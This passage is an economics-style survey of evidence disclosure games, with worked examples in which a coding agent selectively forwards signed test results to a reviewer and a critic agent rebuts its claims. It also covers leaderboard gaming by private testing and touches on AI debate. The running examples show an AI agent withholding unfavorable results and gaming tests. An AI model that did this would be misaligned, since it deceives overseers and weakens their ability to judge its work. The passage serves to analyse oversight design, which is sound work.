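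Jiang (2025, *Module 4*) works through an earlier model of Shin's in which the evidence consists of limits on a single value. Suppose a module's grade is a whole number from 1 to 6, each equally likely. For each level, the agent has an even chance of learning whether the grade reaches it. The agent shows the highest level it knows the module reached and hides any level it knows the module failed to reach. When the reviewer sees "at least 3", the grade could be 3, 4, 5 or 6. But if the grade were 6, the agent would probably have shown a higher level, so the reviewer should weight the four grades in the ratio 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. The expected grade is then about 3.7, compared with 4.5 if the reviewer treats the four grades as equally likely and 3 if the reviewer assumes the worst. As the agent becomes more likely to learn whether the grade reaches each level, the right estimate moves from 4.5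 toward 3.

### Large datasets

In Shin's models, everyone knows which items are good news. In a large dataset, whether an observation is good news may depend on the other observations, because the judge learns from the proportions. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies an advocate that can drop any observations from such a dataset. The judge sees how many observations remain but doesn't know how many there were at the start.

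One of her examples is a program that predicts rain. The table shows how often each outcome occurs if the program is good and if it is bad.

| Outcome | Good program | Bad program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an advocate for a bad program has 900 records: 360 correct dry forecasts, 180 correct rain forecasts, 270 false alarms and 90 missed showers. It can keep all 360 correct dry forecasts and drop other records until 120 correct rain forecasts, 60 false alarms and 60 missed showers remain. Dropping only false alarms would not produce the right proportions. The remaining 600 records look exactly like the full record of a good program. The advocate needed 1.5 times as many records as an honest one, because a good program produces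 correct dry forecasts 1.5 times as often.

Gao works through a case in which the judge starts at even odds that the program is good. The most likely amount of data is half the possible maximum, and the probability falls off evenly on either side. If the advocate shows a record that looks good but is less than a third of the maximum size, the chance that the program is good is 31 percent. It rises to 57 percent for a record half the maximum size. Above two thirds, the judge can be certain the program is good, because no advocate for a bad program could have started with enough data to produce such a record.

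Honest advocates with little data lose from this, because the judge suspects them of trimming a larger dataset even when they show everything they have. Advocates with a bad program and plenty of data gain. When there are three possible qualities, the advocate for the worst program can even do better than the advocate for a middling one with an equally large dataset. In another of Gao's examples, the advocate for a middling program needs twice as much data to pass it off as good, while the advocate for the worst program needs only 1.5 times as much.

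Gao focuses on the equilibrium that is best for the judge, so these losses remain even when the judge interprets the data as well as possible. They disappear as the judge's uncertainty about the size of the original dataset shrinks to zero. When the judge expects more data, the losses grow and the judge becomes more skeptical of every report.

She shows that only the outcomes that best separate a better state from a worse one affect what the judge can learn, which should help a judge with limited attention. With two states there is usually just one such outcome, so in the first rain example the judge could count correct dry forecasts and ignore the rest. If the judge doesn't know in advance which outcomes matter, it should ask for the most detailed records possible, because extra detail never makes it worse off in this equilibrium.

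### When one judge is more skeptical than another

The idea that a judge who expects more evidence will be more skeptical requires a precise definition of "expects more evidence" when evidence comes in many kinds. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, compares pairs of bodies of evidence in which an advocate who holds the larger one could pass for an advocate who holds the smaller one by leaving things out. One judge expects more evidence than another if, for every such pair, the first judge gives higher odds to the larger body relative to the smaller one.

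Rappoport proves that the judge who expects more evidence responds less favorably to every advocate, whatever decision either judge would prefer in each case. If both judges consider the same bodies of evidence possible, the converse holds. A judge who responds less favorably to every advocate under all such preferences must expect more evidence in this sense. Like Gao, he compares the equilibria that are best for the judge. In Dye's model, expecting more evidence means assigning higher odds to each possible piece of evidence relative to having none. Raising p raises these odds, which is why it lowers the silence belief.

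A reviewer who expects an agent to have more evidence on average isn't always more suspicious of what it shows. Suppose an agent can have zero, one or two test results. Reviewer A gives these chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent, and reviewer B gives them 40, 20 and 40 percent. A expects more results on average and is more suspicious of silence. But if the agent shows one result, A thinks the chance that it has a second is one half, while B thinks it is two thirds, so B is more suspicious.

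Rappoport connects his theorem with the "CSI effect" in criminal trials. Shelton, Kim and Barak reported in 2009 that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. If those jurors expect prosecutors to have more forensic evidence, they should count its absence more heavily against the prosecution. A prosecutor choosing a jury would therefore prefer people who think little evidence is available. An advocate also does better if the judge thinks it is more likely to be honest, because an honest advocate reports little only when it has little evidence.

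He also shows that, with some kinds of evidence, an advocate may hide good news as well as bad. In his example, a prosecutor may have a statement from a witness who was at the crime scene at 8 a.m. If so, the prosecutor may also have one from a second witness who was there at 11. One sighting of the defendant committing the crime strengthens the case, but two sightings three hours apart contradict each other, and the court would throw the case out. A juror who hears only the first sighting will suspect the prosecutor of hiding a second. In equilibrium, a prosecutor with one favorable witness may therefore present none.

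### Testing in private and showing the best result

So far, chance has decided how much evidence the advocate has, but an advocate that can run its own tests can keep testing until it gets a favorable result. Suppose the reviewer's form has room for one test result, and the pass rates are still 80 percent for a sound module and 40 percent for a faulty one. If the agent ran the test once, a pass raises the probability that the module is sound from 50 to 67 percent. If it ran the test twice and reported the better result, a pass raises the probability only to 60 percent. With five runs the probability is 52 percent, and with ten it is barely above 50.

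This already happens in AI evaluation. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote on their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a developer can privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. A developer whose models were worse on average could overtake a competitor that submitted only one.

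A judge doesn't need to know exactly how many tests the advocate ran. Arieli and Stewart (2025) give an example in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the judge will adopt it if the chance that it is good is at least 75 percent. After each test, the advocate has an even chance of being able to run another, and the judge knows only these odds. The advocate chooses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 20 percent of the time, repeats it as often as it can, and shows one pass if it gets any. If the test had been run only once, a pass would mean an 83 percent chance that the product is good. With the possible repeats, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the chance is exactly 75 percent, which is just enough for the judge to adopt the product.

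The judge in this example has the right belief on average but still makes wrong decisions. In two thirds of the cases in which it adopts a bad product, the advocate is withholding a failed test result that would prove the product is bad. A judge that corrects for selection can therefore still decide differently than it would with full information. The advocate also anticipates the judge's suspicion and chooses a stricter test than it would need if it could run only one. Arieli and Stewart show that this advocate wins as often as one that commits to the best possible public test and reports the outcome in full, as in Bayesian persuasion.

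Dai and colleagues study an advocate that runs one public test and may then run more in private. Their examples come from drug companies. After regulators had approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the company delayed releasing data from trials that linked the drug to heart problems. GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

They find that private testing does not limit the advocate if the judge knows how many extra tests were possible. Suppose the reviewer knows the agent could run at most three more tests. The agent can run three meaningless ones and forward all the results. The reviewer then knows the agent isn't hiding any results, because it had no tests left to run.

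If the reviewer doesn't know the limit, the agent can't prove this, and its own freedom may hurt it. Suppose the reviewer rejects a module if its chance of being sound is below one third, approves a limited rollout between one third and two thirds, and approves a full rollout above that. The three decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the agent. If the chance starts below one third, the agent's ideal public test raises it to exactly one third when the module passes, just enough for a limited rollout.

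But an agent with a private test left could run one that settles the question and show the result only if the module is sound. It would get a full rollout for a sound module and keep the limited rollout for a faulty one. A reviewer who expects this will take the lack of a conclusive result as a bad sign, and so will no longer approve a limited rollout after the public test alone. Dai and colleagues show that if the agent has an even chance of being able to run one private test, no equilibrium gives it the payoff of its ideal public test.

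The problem doesn't arise in the prosecutor example from Bayesian persuasion. Once the judge is willing to convict, the prosecutor can't gain from more evidence, so the judge has no reason to suspect a hidden search for it. In general, the agent's loss depends on whether it could gain by proving more after its ideal public test, and whether the reviewer is sufficiently unsure how many tests the agent could run.

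Uncertainty about the number of private tests available to the agent can also help the reviewer. If that number has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the agent reveals everything in the first public test. However many results the agent forwards, the reviewer can still suspect it of hiding a conclusive failure, and so assumes the worst about anything short of proof. The agent therefore gains nothing from a vaguer test. But the same game may have other equilibria, some much better for the agent.

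### What the judge has to know

Every correction in these models relies on a number that the judge can't get from the disclosed evidence: the chance that the advocate has anything, the share of outcomes it has learned, the size of its dataset, or the number of tests it could run. Gao points out that in the equilibrium she studies, every report looks like a complete dataset, so nobody could tell from the reports alone that advocates were dropping observations.

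A reviewer who wrongly guesses how likely the agent is to have a grade can badly misjudge silence. Suppose the reviewer believes this probability is 0.5, and so values silence at 0.41, when the true probability is 0.9. The agent hides every grade below 0.41, so silence is really worth only about 0.27, and the mistake rewards agents that hide evidence. If the reviewer instead believes the probability is 0.9 when it is 0.5, silence is valued at 0.24 but is really worth about 0.43, which mostly punishes agents that have no evidence.

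A source of information that the advocate doesn't control therefore helps the judge a great deal. If the signing server published the number of tests it had run, the reviewer would know how many results were missing and could treat them as failures. Numbering the results would help less. An agent that forwarded tests 1, 2 and 5 would reveal that tests 3 and 4 exist, but it could still hide every test after 5.

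## When a claim can be proved only in part, and what an opponent adds

In the earlier examples, an agent that held a grade could usually prove it exactly, but real evidence often proves less. For example, a clean run under heavy load rules out the worst faults in a module but doesn't show that the module has no faults. Partial provability means that an advocate can prove some true statements about what it knows but not all of them. A lone advocate can then often keep some states hidden, even from a judge who is as suspicious as possible. An opponent can reveal many of these states with surprisingly little evidence.

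### Three grades and one log

Suppose the payment module has a grade of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the reviewer again scales the rollout to the grade they expect. The server now signs logs instead of the grade itself, and each log rules out one grade the module doesn't have. A module with a 3 therefore has one log that rules out a 1 and another that rules out a 2. The reviewer has time to read only one log.

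The coding agent knows the module's grade and wants the largest possible rollout. In one equilibrium, an agent with a 2 or a 3 shows the log that rules out a 1. The reviewer can't tell these two grades apart and expects 2.5, so modules with either grade, two thirds of the total, get the wrong rollout. An agent with a 1 doesn't have that log, and the reviewer infers a 1 whether the agent shows something else or nothing.

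More suspicion wouldn't let the reviewer learn every grade, because any message an agent with a 3 can send could also come from some agent with a lower grade. An agent with a 2 can also rule out a 1, an agent with a 1 can also rule out a 2, and both can stay silent. In the terms of Hagenbach and colleagues, a 3 has no message for which it is the worst-case type.

Economists describe these limits with a set M(s), the messages an advocate can send in state s. If M(s) contains a message that no other state allows, the advocate can prove s. If every message in M(s) also belongs to M(s′), an advocate in s′ can always pass for one in s. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, shows that many familiar models fit this description, including coarse ratings and Dye's model. Cheap talk is the extreme case, because every state allows the same messages.

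### Evidence the advocate gathers in secret

Full disclosure can still occur under partial provability if the advocate chooses what to find out and the judge can't observe the choice. Suppose, adapting Escudé's main example, that the module has a 25 percent chance of being sound and the agent can run any test it likes, in private and for free. The server will certify only that the agent's results put the chance of soundness at 50 percent or more. The reviewer allows a limited rollout if it thinks the chance is at least 40 percent, and a full one if it thinks the chance is at least 80 percent. A limited rollout is worth 1 to the agent, a full one 3, and a rejection 0.

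If the reviewer could watch the testing, the agent would choose a test that every sound module passes and that raises a passing module's chance of being sound to exactly 80 percent. About 31 percent of modules would pass it. If the reviewer can't watch, the agent could switch to an easier test that raises that chance only to 70 percent. About 36 percent of modules would pass, and the server would issue the same certificate. As long as the reviewer takes the certificate to mean any chance above 50 percent, the agent gains by making the test easier. The only stable reading is therefore 50 percent, the lowest chance the certificate allows.

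The agent then runs a test that half of all modules pass, and a failure proves that the module is faulty. The agent keeps nothing back, so after a pass, the agent and the reviewer both believe there is a 50 percent chance that the module is sound. After a failure, both know it is faulty.

Escudé proves that every equilibrium works this way if the advocate can "prove news better than the prior". The advocate must have at least one message that would get it strictly more than presenting no evidence, even if the message is read as skeptically as possible. A certificate with a bar of 30 percent would fail this test, because the reviewer rejects the module at 30 percent just as at 25. An equilibrium then exists in which the agent learns nothing and reveals nothing.

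In the 2024 version of *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé stresses that full revelation would typically fail if the advocate had received the same information from outside. An agent that happened to receive results sometimes worth 60 percent and sometimes worth 90 percent would show the same certificate in both cases, and the reviewer would have to average the two.

The reviewer in this example makes the full-information decision, but the evidence is weak, since half of the modules that get a limited rollout are faulty. Under a stricter certificate, which the server issues only when the module is certain to be sound, the agent runs a test that settles the question and reveals the answer. These results assume that testing is free and that the agent can design any test it wants. If the agent is limited to existing logs, the example with three grades applies instead.

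### What an opponent changes

A critic is a second AI agent that knows what the first one knows but wants the smallest possible rollout, so the two are opposed advocates. Suppose for now that either can prove the grade exactly, and that the reviewer always values silence at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, as before. With the first agent alone, this reviewer never learned when the grade was 1 or 2. The critic reveals both grades, because each leads to a smaller rollout than silence does. The reviewer now learns every grade without being suspicious of either agent.

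Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between advocates may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both what matters to the decision and what the advocates want. This is the unraveling argument, which needs only one advocate. If the judge lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't always enough, but it is if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

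Let d(s) be the full-information decision in state s. "Sufficiently opposed" means that for every state s, and every other decision d that the judge might make, some advocate who can prove s strictly prefers d(s) to d. Gentzkow and Kamenica say more briefly that in each state, some advocate wants that state to be known.

To prove this, suppose there were an equilibrium in which the true state is s and the judge makes some decision d other than d(s). By the condition, some advocate prefers d(s) and can prove s. That advocate would do better by proving s, since the judge would then choose d(s), so this is not an equilibrium.

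The argument assumes that the judge understands a proof and acts on it. It assumes nothing about how the judge reads silence or vague statements, so it holds however naive the judge is about them. The judge also doesn't need to know which way each advocate leans.

Two strictly opposed advocates always meet the condition if each can prove the state. When the choice is between approving and rejecting, one of them wants whichever decision is right. When the decision varies by degree, the agent corrects a rollout that is too small and the critic corrects one that is too large. The advocates' biases don't have to be absolute. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies two advocates who each agree with the judge when the evidence is strong enough, but one requires stronger evidence than the judge does and the other accepts weaker evidence. At least one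 of them still prefers the right action in every state. The paper proves that in its benchmark case, where evidence is verifiable, an opposed advocate forces the full-information decision.

An opponent also removes two of the problems that a lone agent caused. First, the agent could prove only "at least six tests passed" and so win approval for modules with exactly six passes. A critic that knows the results would prove "exactly six", and the reviewer would reject the module. Second, an agent that might have no grade could hide a bad one. Suppose the server delivers the grade either to both advocates or to neither. Whatever value the reviewer gives to silence, the agent shows every grade above it and the critic shows every grade below it. If both stay silent, neither has a grade, so the reviewer can safely value silence at the average.

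A naive reviewer may not learn the truth even when the advocates partly disagree. Suppose again that the module has one of four grades, and that the second advocate wants a rollout suited to a grade of 3. If the true grade is 1 or 2, both advocates prefer the 2.5 that a naive reviewer assigns to silence, so neither shows the grade. A skeptical reviewer who reads silence as a 1 would learn the true grade in all four cases. Milgrom and Roberts find more generally that when the advocates' interests are less opposed, the judge may need both competition and skepticism.

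### Accept a claim unless someone refutes it

The last proof requires an advocate who can prove the true state. Lipman and Seppi showed that much less evidence can be enough when advocates oppose each other. Suppose, in the three-grade example, that each log rules out one wrong grade, and that only the critic has the logs and can show just one. The agent has no evidence, but it speaks first and names a grade.

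The reviewer accepts the named grade unless the critic's log rules it out, in which case the reviewer assumes the lowest grade that the log still allows. The table shows the grade the reviewer reaches when the critic gives the reply that is best for the critic.

| True grade | Agent names 1 | Agent names 2 | Agent names 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

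An agent with a 2 or a 3 gets more than a 1 only by telling the truth, and an agent with a 1 gets a 1 whatever it says. So the reviewer always assigns the right grade, although nobody has proved any grade.

Neither advocate could have achieved this alone. Without the critic, the agent's claim would be cheap talk, with the same effect in every state. A critic acting alone with one log would face the agent's earlier problem in reverse, and couldn't separate a 1 from both of the other grades. Together they reveal everything, because the critic can refute the agent's claim of a 3 when it is false but not when it is true.

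Lipman's *Language and Economics* (2002) gives a version with 1,000 states and time for two messages. If the critic sends both, some pair of messages must leave the judge unable to distinguish at least 998 states. If the agent makes a claim and the critic replies, the judge learns the state exactly. Lipman notes that the judge is better off with this exchange than with 500 pieces of evidence from the critic.

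The general result comes from Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*. In the slightly simplified form that Lipman presents, any number of advocates know the state and have access to the same evidence. They speak in sequence. The order may be fixed or may depend on what they say, but everyone gets at least one turn. On each turn an advocate claims a state and shows a piece of evidence. The judge applies a rule that Lipman calls "believe unless refuted":

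1. Accept the first claim provisionally, if the evidence shown with it meets the burden of proof for that claim.
2. Keep that claim until an advocate shows evidence that could not exist if it were true. The refuting advocate's own claim then replaces it, if it meets its own burden of proof.
3. After the last turn, adopt the claim that still stands.

If a claim comes with evidence that is too weak, the judge treats it as a claim of some other state for which that evidence is strong enough. The judge can choose that other state by any rule the advocates know in advance.

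The burden of proof deals with false claims that nobody could refute. Suppose the only certificates are "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". If the true grade is 1, the only available certificate is "at least 1", which is also true of a module with a 3, so the critic cannot refute a claim of 3. The reviewer should therefore accept a claim of 3 only with the certificate "at least 3", which an agent with a 1 doesn't have. In general, let B(s) be the messages in M(s) that are not available in any state t where M(t) is a strict subset of M(s). A claim of s must come with a message from B(s).

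Lipman and Seppi's provability condition is called refutability. It requires that for any true state s and any false claim s′, some message in B(s), the set of messages available in s, is impossible in s′. The only exception is when s′ allows every message in B(s) and at least one more. An advocate can refute the false claim and support the true one with a single message that is possible in s but not in s′. The condition fails if two states have exactly the same evidence, because no message can distinguish them.

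The advocates' preferences must also conflict, meaning that for any two decisions the judge might reach, one advocate strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second. Under these two conditions, the judge who follows the rule reaches the truth in every equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose instead that the true state is s but the judge ends up with s′ and makes a different decision. Some advocate prefers the decision that goes with s, and that advocate gets a turn. Consider the claim s″ that stands when the turn comes. If everything provable in s were also provable in s″, with more besides, then s″ would have needed evidence that does not exist in s, and nobody could have shown it. So refutability applies, and the advocate can show a message from B(s) that is impossible in s″ and claim s. Nobody can refute s afterward, because it is true. The advocate would gain by doing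 this, so the judge could not have ended up with s′. (If s already stood at that point, it would have survived to the end.)

In the example of the ten stress tests, the rule spares the reviewer from reading most of the results. Suppose each advocate can show only one signed result. The agent states the outcome of all ten tests, and the critic looks for one mistake. There are 1,024 possible lists of outcomes, but any two differ in at least one test, so a single result can refute any false list. The reviewer therefore learns all ten outcomes by reading at most two results. Lipman gives the general form of this example, in which the state consists of many separate facts and each advocate can demonstrate a fixed number of them.

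### Why little evidence is enough

A lone advocate with a 3 needs one message that rules out every lower grade. An advocate with an opponent can wait to see which claim the opponent makes, so for each false claim, it needs only some message that rules that claim out. In the example with the logs, one log rules out a 1 and another rules out a 2, but no log rules out both. Lipman and Seppi explain that when preferences conflict, somebody always has a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

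The judge needs to know less to apply this rule than to make the corrections in the previous section. The reviewer doesn't need to know how likely each grade is, how likely the advocates are to have evidence, or what strategies they are using. Nor does the reviewer need to know which advocate wants which outcome, only that their interests conflict. But the reviewer still has to know which evidence could exist in which state, because otherwise they can't recognize a refutation or apply the burden of proof.

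The rule also depends on the advocates taking turns. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) had already examined simultaneous and sequential speaking, along with the number of advocates and the relationship between their preferences. In the example with three grades, suppose the module has a 1 and the critic must choose its log before hearing the agent's claim. The agent can name a 2 or a 3 at random, so the critic has to guess which one to rule out. If both play optimally, a false claim survives five times in nine, and a reviewer who keeps to the rule gives the module an average grade of 1.67.

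Speaking last gives an advocate a lot of power, which matters if someone makes a mistake. Suppose seven of the ten tests passed, but the agent wrongly claims eight. The critic can refute the claim with one failed test and then claim that almost every other test failed too. If nobody speaks after that, the reviewer accepts the critic's claim and ends up much further from the truth than if they had believed the agent. In equilibrium this never happens, because the agent foresees it and states the results correctly. But the rule is harsh on an advocate that is honest and slightly confused.

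### Advocates who agree, or make a deal

If both advocates want the larger rollout, neither has any reason to refute an exaggerated claim. A reviewer who follows the rule would then accept a 3 every time, although the average grade is 2. Assuming the worst about the agent's evidence would never lead the reviewer to overrate a module. The rule therefore requires more trust than skeptical inference does, and it is riskier if the judge is wrong about whether the advocates' interests conflict.

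Rival advocates can also share an interest. Suppose two agents have each written a payment module, and the reviewer may choose either module or neither. Each agent wants its own module chosen and doesn't care which of the other two outcomes happens. The agents readily expose faults that only the rival module has. But if both modules rely on the same faulty library, the right decision is to choose neither, and neither agent prefers that to having its own module chosen. The agent whose module loses also gains nothing by exposing the library. Lipman and Seppi's condition fails here because it covers every pair of decisions, including decisions that no advocate defends. The condition would hold if there were a third advocate that gains when both modules are rejected.

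Opposed advocates may also be able to make a deal. Suppose a wrong approval is worth 3 to the agent and costs the critic 1. The agent can pay the critic 2 to keep quiet, and both come out ahead by 1. If the critic would lose 3, no payment could benefit both of them. So if the advocates can pay each other, they must want opposite decisions and also have balanced stakes, so that a wrong decision leaves them no joint gain to divide.

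### Evidence on one side, and claims nobody can refute

Lipman's example with 1,000 states shows that the rule can work even if one side holds all the evidence, but the order of speaking then matters. If the agent has the logs and the critic has none, the critic should name a grade first and the agent should reply. The critic would like to understate the grade, but the agent can refute any understatement, and the reviewer would then assume a 3. The critic therefore names the true grade.

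In the opposite order, the critic adds nothing to what the reviewer learns from the agent's log. The agent shows its most favorable log, and the critic can answer only with words. The critic always wants the smallest rollout, so it would say the same thing whether or not the agent had exaggerated, and having an opponent doesn't help unless someone can check what the other side claims.

These arrangements still assume that both sides know the state. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, each advocate instead draws its own evidence. As long as messages cost nothing, an advocate uses the same disclosure threshold with an opponent as it would alone, because its best strategy is still to send the message that leaves the judge with the most favorable belief, whatever the opponent adds. The judge benefits only from seeing the opponent's evidence as well.

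In an intermediate case, both advocates might hold the same evidence, but neither can be sure that the other does. Suppose the grade can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent and the critic each have an independent 1/2 chance of receiving it from the server. In equilibrium, the agent shows grades above 1/2, the critic shows grades below 1/2, and the reviewer estimates the grade at 1/2 if both are silent. Without a critic, the agent would hide only grades below 0.41. It hides more when there is a critic because the critic's silence makes the reviewer less suspicious that the agent is hiding a low grade. Each advocate reveals half of the grades the other hides. But in a third of the cases in which at least one of them has the grade, the reviewer never sees it.

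Sometimes an opponent knows that a claim is false but can't prove it. Suppose a module that deserves a 1 and a module that deserves a 2 would have identical logs, but both advocates know from experience which grade is right. The agent will say 2 and the critic will say 1, whatever the truth is. No rule can make them reveal the true grade, so the reviewer's best estimate is 1.5.

A gap in the evidence can also affect only one side's claims. Suppose no log can rule out a 3, but there is a log against a 1 or a 2 whenever that grade is false, and each advocate can show one log. If the agent speaks first, the critic can't refute a claim of 3, and the agent can't prove it with a single log. The reviewer must either believe every claim of 3 or reject even the true ones. But if the critic speaks first, the agent can refute any grade that is too low, and the reviewer can learn all three grades by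 concluding that the grade is 3 whenever the agent refutes the critic's claim. To make up for the missing evidence in this way, the reviewer has to know that the critic wants a small rollout, which the general rule didn't require.

The rule is weaker when the opponent can refute a false claim only some of the time. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an agent that makes a claim and a critic that replies with a log, the critic fails to find the right log with probability q. An agent with a 1 will name a 3 whenever q is above zero, because a refuted claim still leaves it with a 1. An agent with a 2 that names a 3 gets 1 + 2q on average, so it lies only if q is above one half. As q rises, false reports therefore appear first for the modules with a 1, where an honest report matters most. A penalty for refuted claims would help if it left the agent worse off than a 1 does. Obfuscated arguments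 are a harder version of this problem in AI debate.

### Should the judge investigate instead?

A judge who doubts the advocates could ignore them and look for evidence directly. Lawyers call this an inquisitorial procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the parties make their cases and the judge decides between them. Shin (1997), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares the two in a model where the parties report selectively. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if an investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties.

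Shin attributes the adversarial procedure's advantage to increasing returns. The better informed a party already is, the more the procedure gains from further improving that party's information. The arbitrator's information has no such increasing returns under the inquisitorial procedure.

For example, a reviewer must decide whether to approve a module that is equally likely to deserve approval or rejection. The agent has an 80 percent chance of finding proof when approval is right, and the critic has a 40 percent chance of finding proof when rejection is right. Each shows proof if it has any. If neither does, the reviewer should reject the module, because silence is three times as likely when rejection is right. The reviewer then errs only when approval is right and the agent found no proof, which happens 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who investigates alone has a 60 percent chance of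 learning the answer and otherwise tosses a coin, and so errs 20 percent of the time.

With these two advocates, the error rate depends only on how well informed the better-informed one is. Raising the critic's chance of being informed from 20 to 40 percent would not change the error rate, while raising the agent's from 80 to 100 percent would eliminate all errors. The agent's information therefore matters more once the agent is better informed than the critic, as in Shin's account.

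The reviewer gets this advantage only by knowing which side was more likely to find proof and treating that side's silence as evidence against it. A reviewer who tossed a coin whenever neither side had proof would err 20 percent of the time, the same as the reviewer who investigates alone. If both advocates had a 60 percent chance of finding proof, silence would carry no information, and the two procedures would be equally good in this example. The reviewer in the adversarial procedure therefore needs the kind of knowledge that Lipman and Seppi's judge did not need.

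Other comparisons are less favorable to the adversarial procedure. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model evidence as costly to produce. Under their adversarial regime, the court bases its estimate on the difference between the two sides' most favorable pieces of evidence, while a neutral investigator uses the average of a sample. They find that neither regime dominates. The investigator has no side to favor but has worse information than the parties.

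How well each side investigates can also depend on its wealth. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits their spending on investigation, so the level of justice may be inefficient and the inequalities large. The inquisitorial procedure can then be the better choice because the state controls all the spending. Kartik and colleagues add that if showing evidence is costly, a second advocate can leave the judge worse off, even when the two are opposed.

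## When showing, hiding or faking evidence has a cost

A firm that hands over documents in a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort and redact them, and a drinks company that reveals its ingredients may give its recipe to rivals. Kartik and colleagues use these examples to illustrate disclosure costs, which an advocate bears when it shows evidence. Concealment costs are those it bears when it hides evidence, such as a fine if an auditor finds it later. The two kinds of cost have opposite effects on how much a judge gains from hearing a second advocate.

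### One advocate who pays to disclose

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that a disclosure cost prevents unraveling even if the judge knows that the advocate has the evidence. Suppose the server gives the payment module a grade between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the coding agent always receives it. Forwarding the grade costs the agent c, in the same units as the grade. The agent forwards it only if the grade minus c is at least as much as the agent would earn by staying silent.

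Agents therefore hide grades below some threshold t, and the reviewer values silence at the average hidden grade, t/2. An agent with a grade of exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If revealing a grade costs 0.1, agents with grades below 0.2, the worst fifth, stay silent, and the reviewer values their silence at 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no agent reveals a grade, because even one with a perfect grade would net no more than the average of 0.5 that it gets by staying silent.

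The reviewer knows that every silent agent here is hiding a grade, whereas Dye's advocate may have nothing to show. More suspicion would help only for a while. If the reviewer read silence as a grade of 0, agents would hide only grades below 0.1. But those grades average 0.05, so a reviewer who noticed this would start reading silence as 0.05, and more agents would stay silent. This would continue until the reviewer read silence as 0.1.

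The agent loses from this too. Smith points out that disclosure can't raise the agent's average payoff, because a rational judge is right on average whatever is disclosed. The agent loses 0.1 by showing its grade, which it does in four cases out of five, so its average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.42. It would do better if it could promise in advance never to show a grade, but an agent that then received a good one would want to break the promise.

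The threshold depends on the precision of the evidence as well as the cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold falls as the evidence becomes more precise, because withholding precise evidence harms an advocate more.

### Costs that vary

Real costs differ from one advocate to another, and the judge may not know them. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat the cost as a random amount that only the advocate knows. Their model reduces to Verrecchia's if the cost is always the same, and to Dye's if it is either zero or infinite, because an agent with no grade is in the same position as one whose cost of showing it is infinite. When they fit the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they find a high average cost and large differences between managers.

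They also show that full disclosure can be an equilibrium even when showing evidence has a cost, provided the worst possible evidence is worth 0 and the cost never exceeds the value of the evidence. Suppose that showing a grade costs the agent 30 percent of the grade instead of a flat 0.1. If the reviewer values silence at s, agents stay silent when their grade is below s/0.7. Those grades average about 0.71s, which is less than s, so the reviewer has to keep lowering s until it reaches 0 and agents show every grade.

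At 60 percent, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but so is complete silence. If nobody discloses, silence is worth 0.5, and an agent with a perfect grade would get only 0.4 after the cost of showing it. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium with the most silence is more plausible. An agent could ask the reviewer to value its silence at 0.5. Exactly the agents that gain from this would ask, so the reviewer would be right to agree.

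When there are several equilibria, a higher cost can come with more disclosure. In one of their examples, the cost is 3 and the population mixes two kinds of firm. Silence may be worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, depending on the equilibrium, and in the middle one firms disclose more when the cost rises. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) reports the same reversal in the equilibrium with more disclosure when there are two. An advocate at the threshold will accept a higher cost only if the judge reads silence more harshly, and in these equilibria that requires a lower threshold.

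Even a flat cost allows full disclosure if agents can also spend money on reports that prove nothing. Suppose real proof costs 0.1. An agent with a grade of 0.06 publicly spends 0.06 on a worthless report, and the reviewer takes the amount spent to be the grade. Agents with grades above 0.1 do better paying for proof. But every agent with a lower grade nets zero however much it spends, so it gains nothing by choosing the amount that reveals its grade.

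### How a second advocate changes what the first one shows

In Kartik and colleagues' model, the advocates draw their evidence independently, and each gains in proportion to how far the judge's belief moves in its favor. The results depend on the net cost of a message, which is the cost of disclosing evidence minus the cost of concealing it.

When messages are free, a second advocate doesn't affect the first one's disclosure threshold. A cost changes this because it creates a disagreement between the advocate and the judge. Suppose showing its evidence costs the coding agent 0.2, and the evidence puts the probability that the module is sound at 0.6. If the reviewer would put that probability at 0.4 when the agent stays silent, the agent is at its threshold, because showing the evidence would raise the reviewer's belief by 0.2, which equals the cost. The agent is therefore more optimistic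 about the module than a reviewer who has heard nothing from it.

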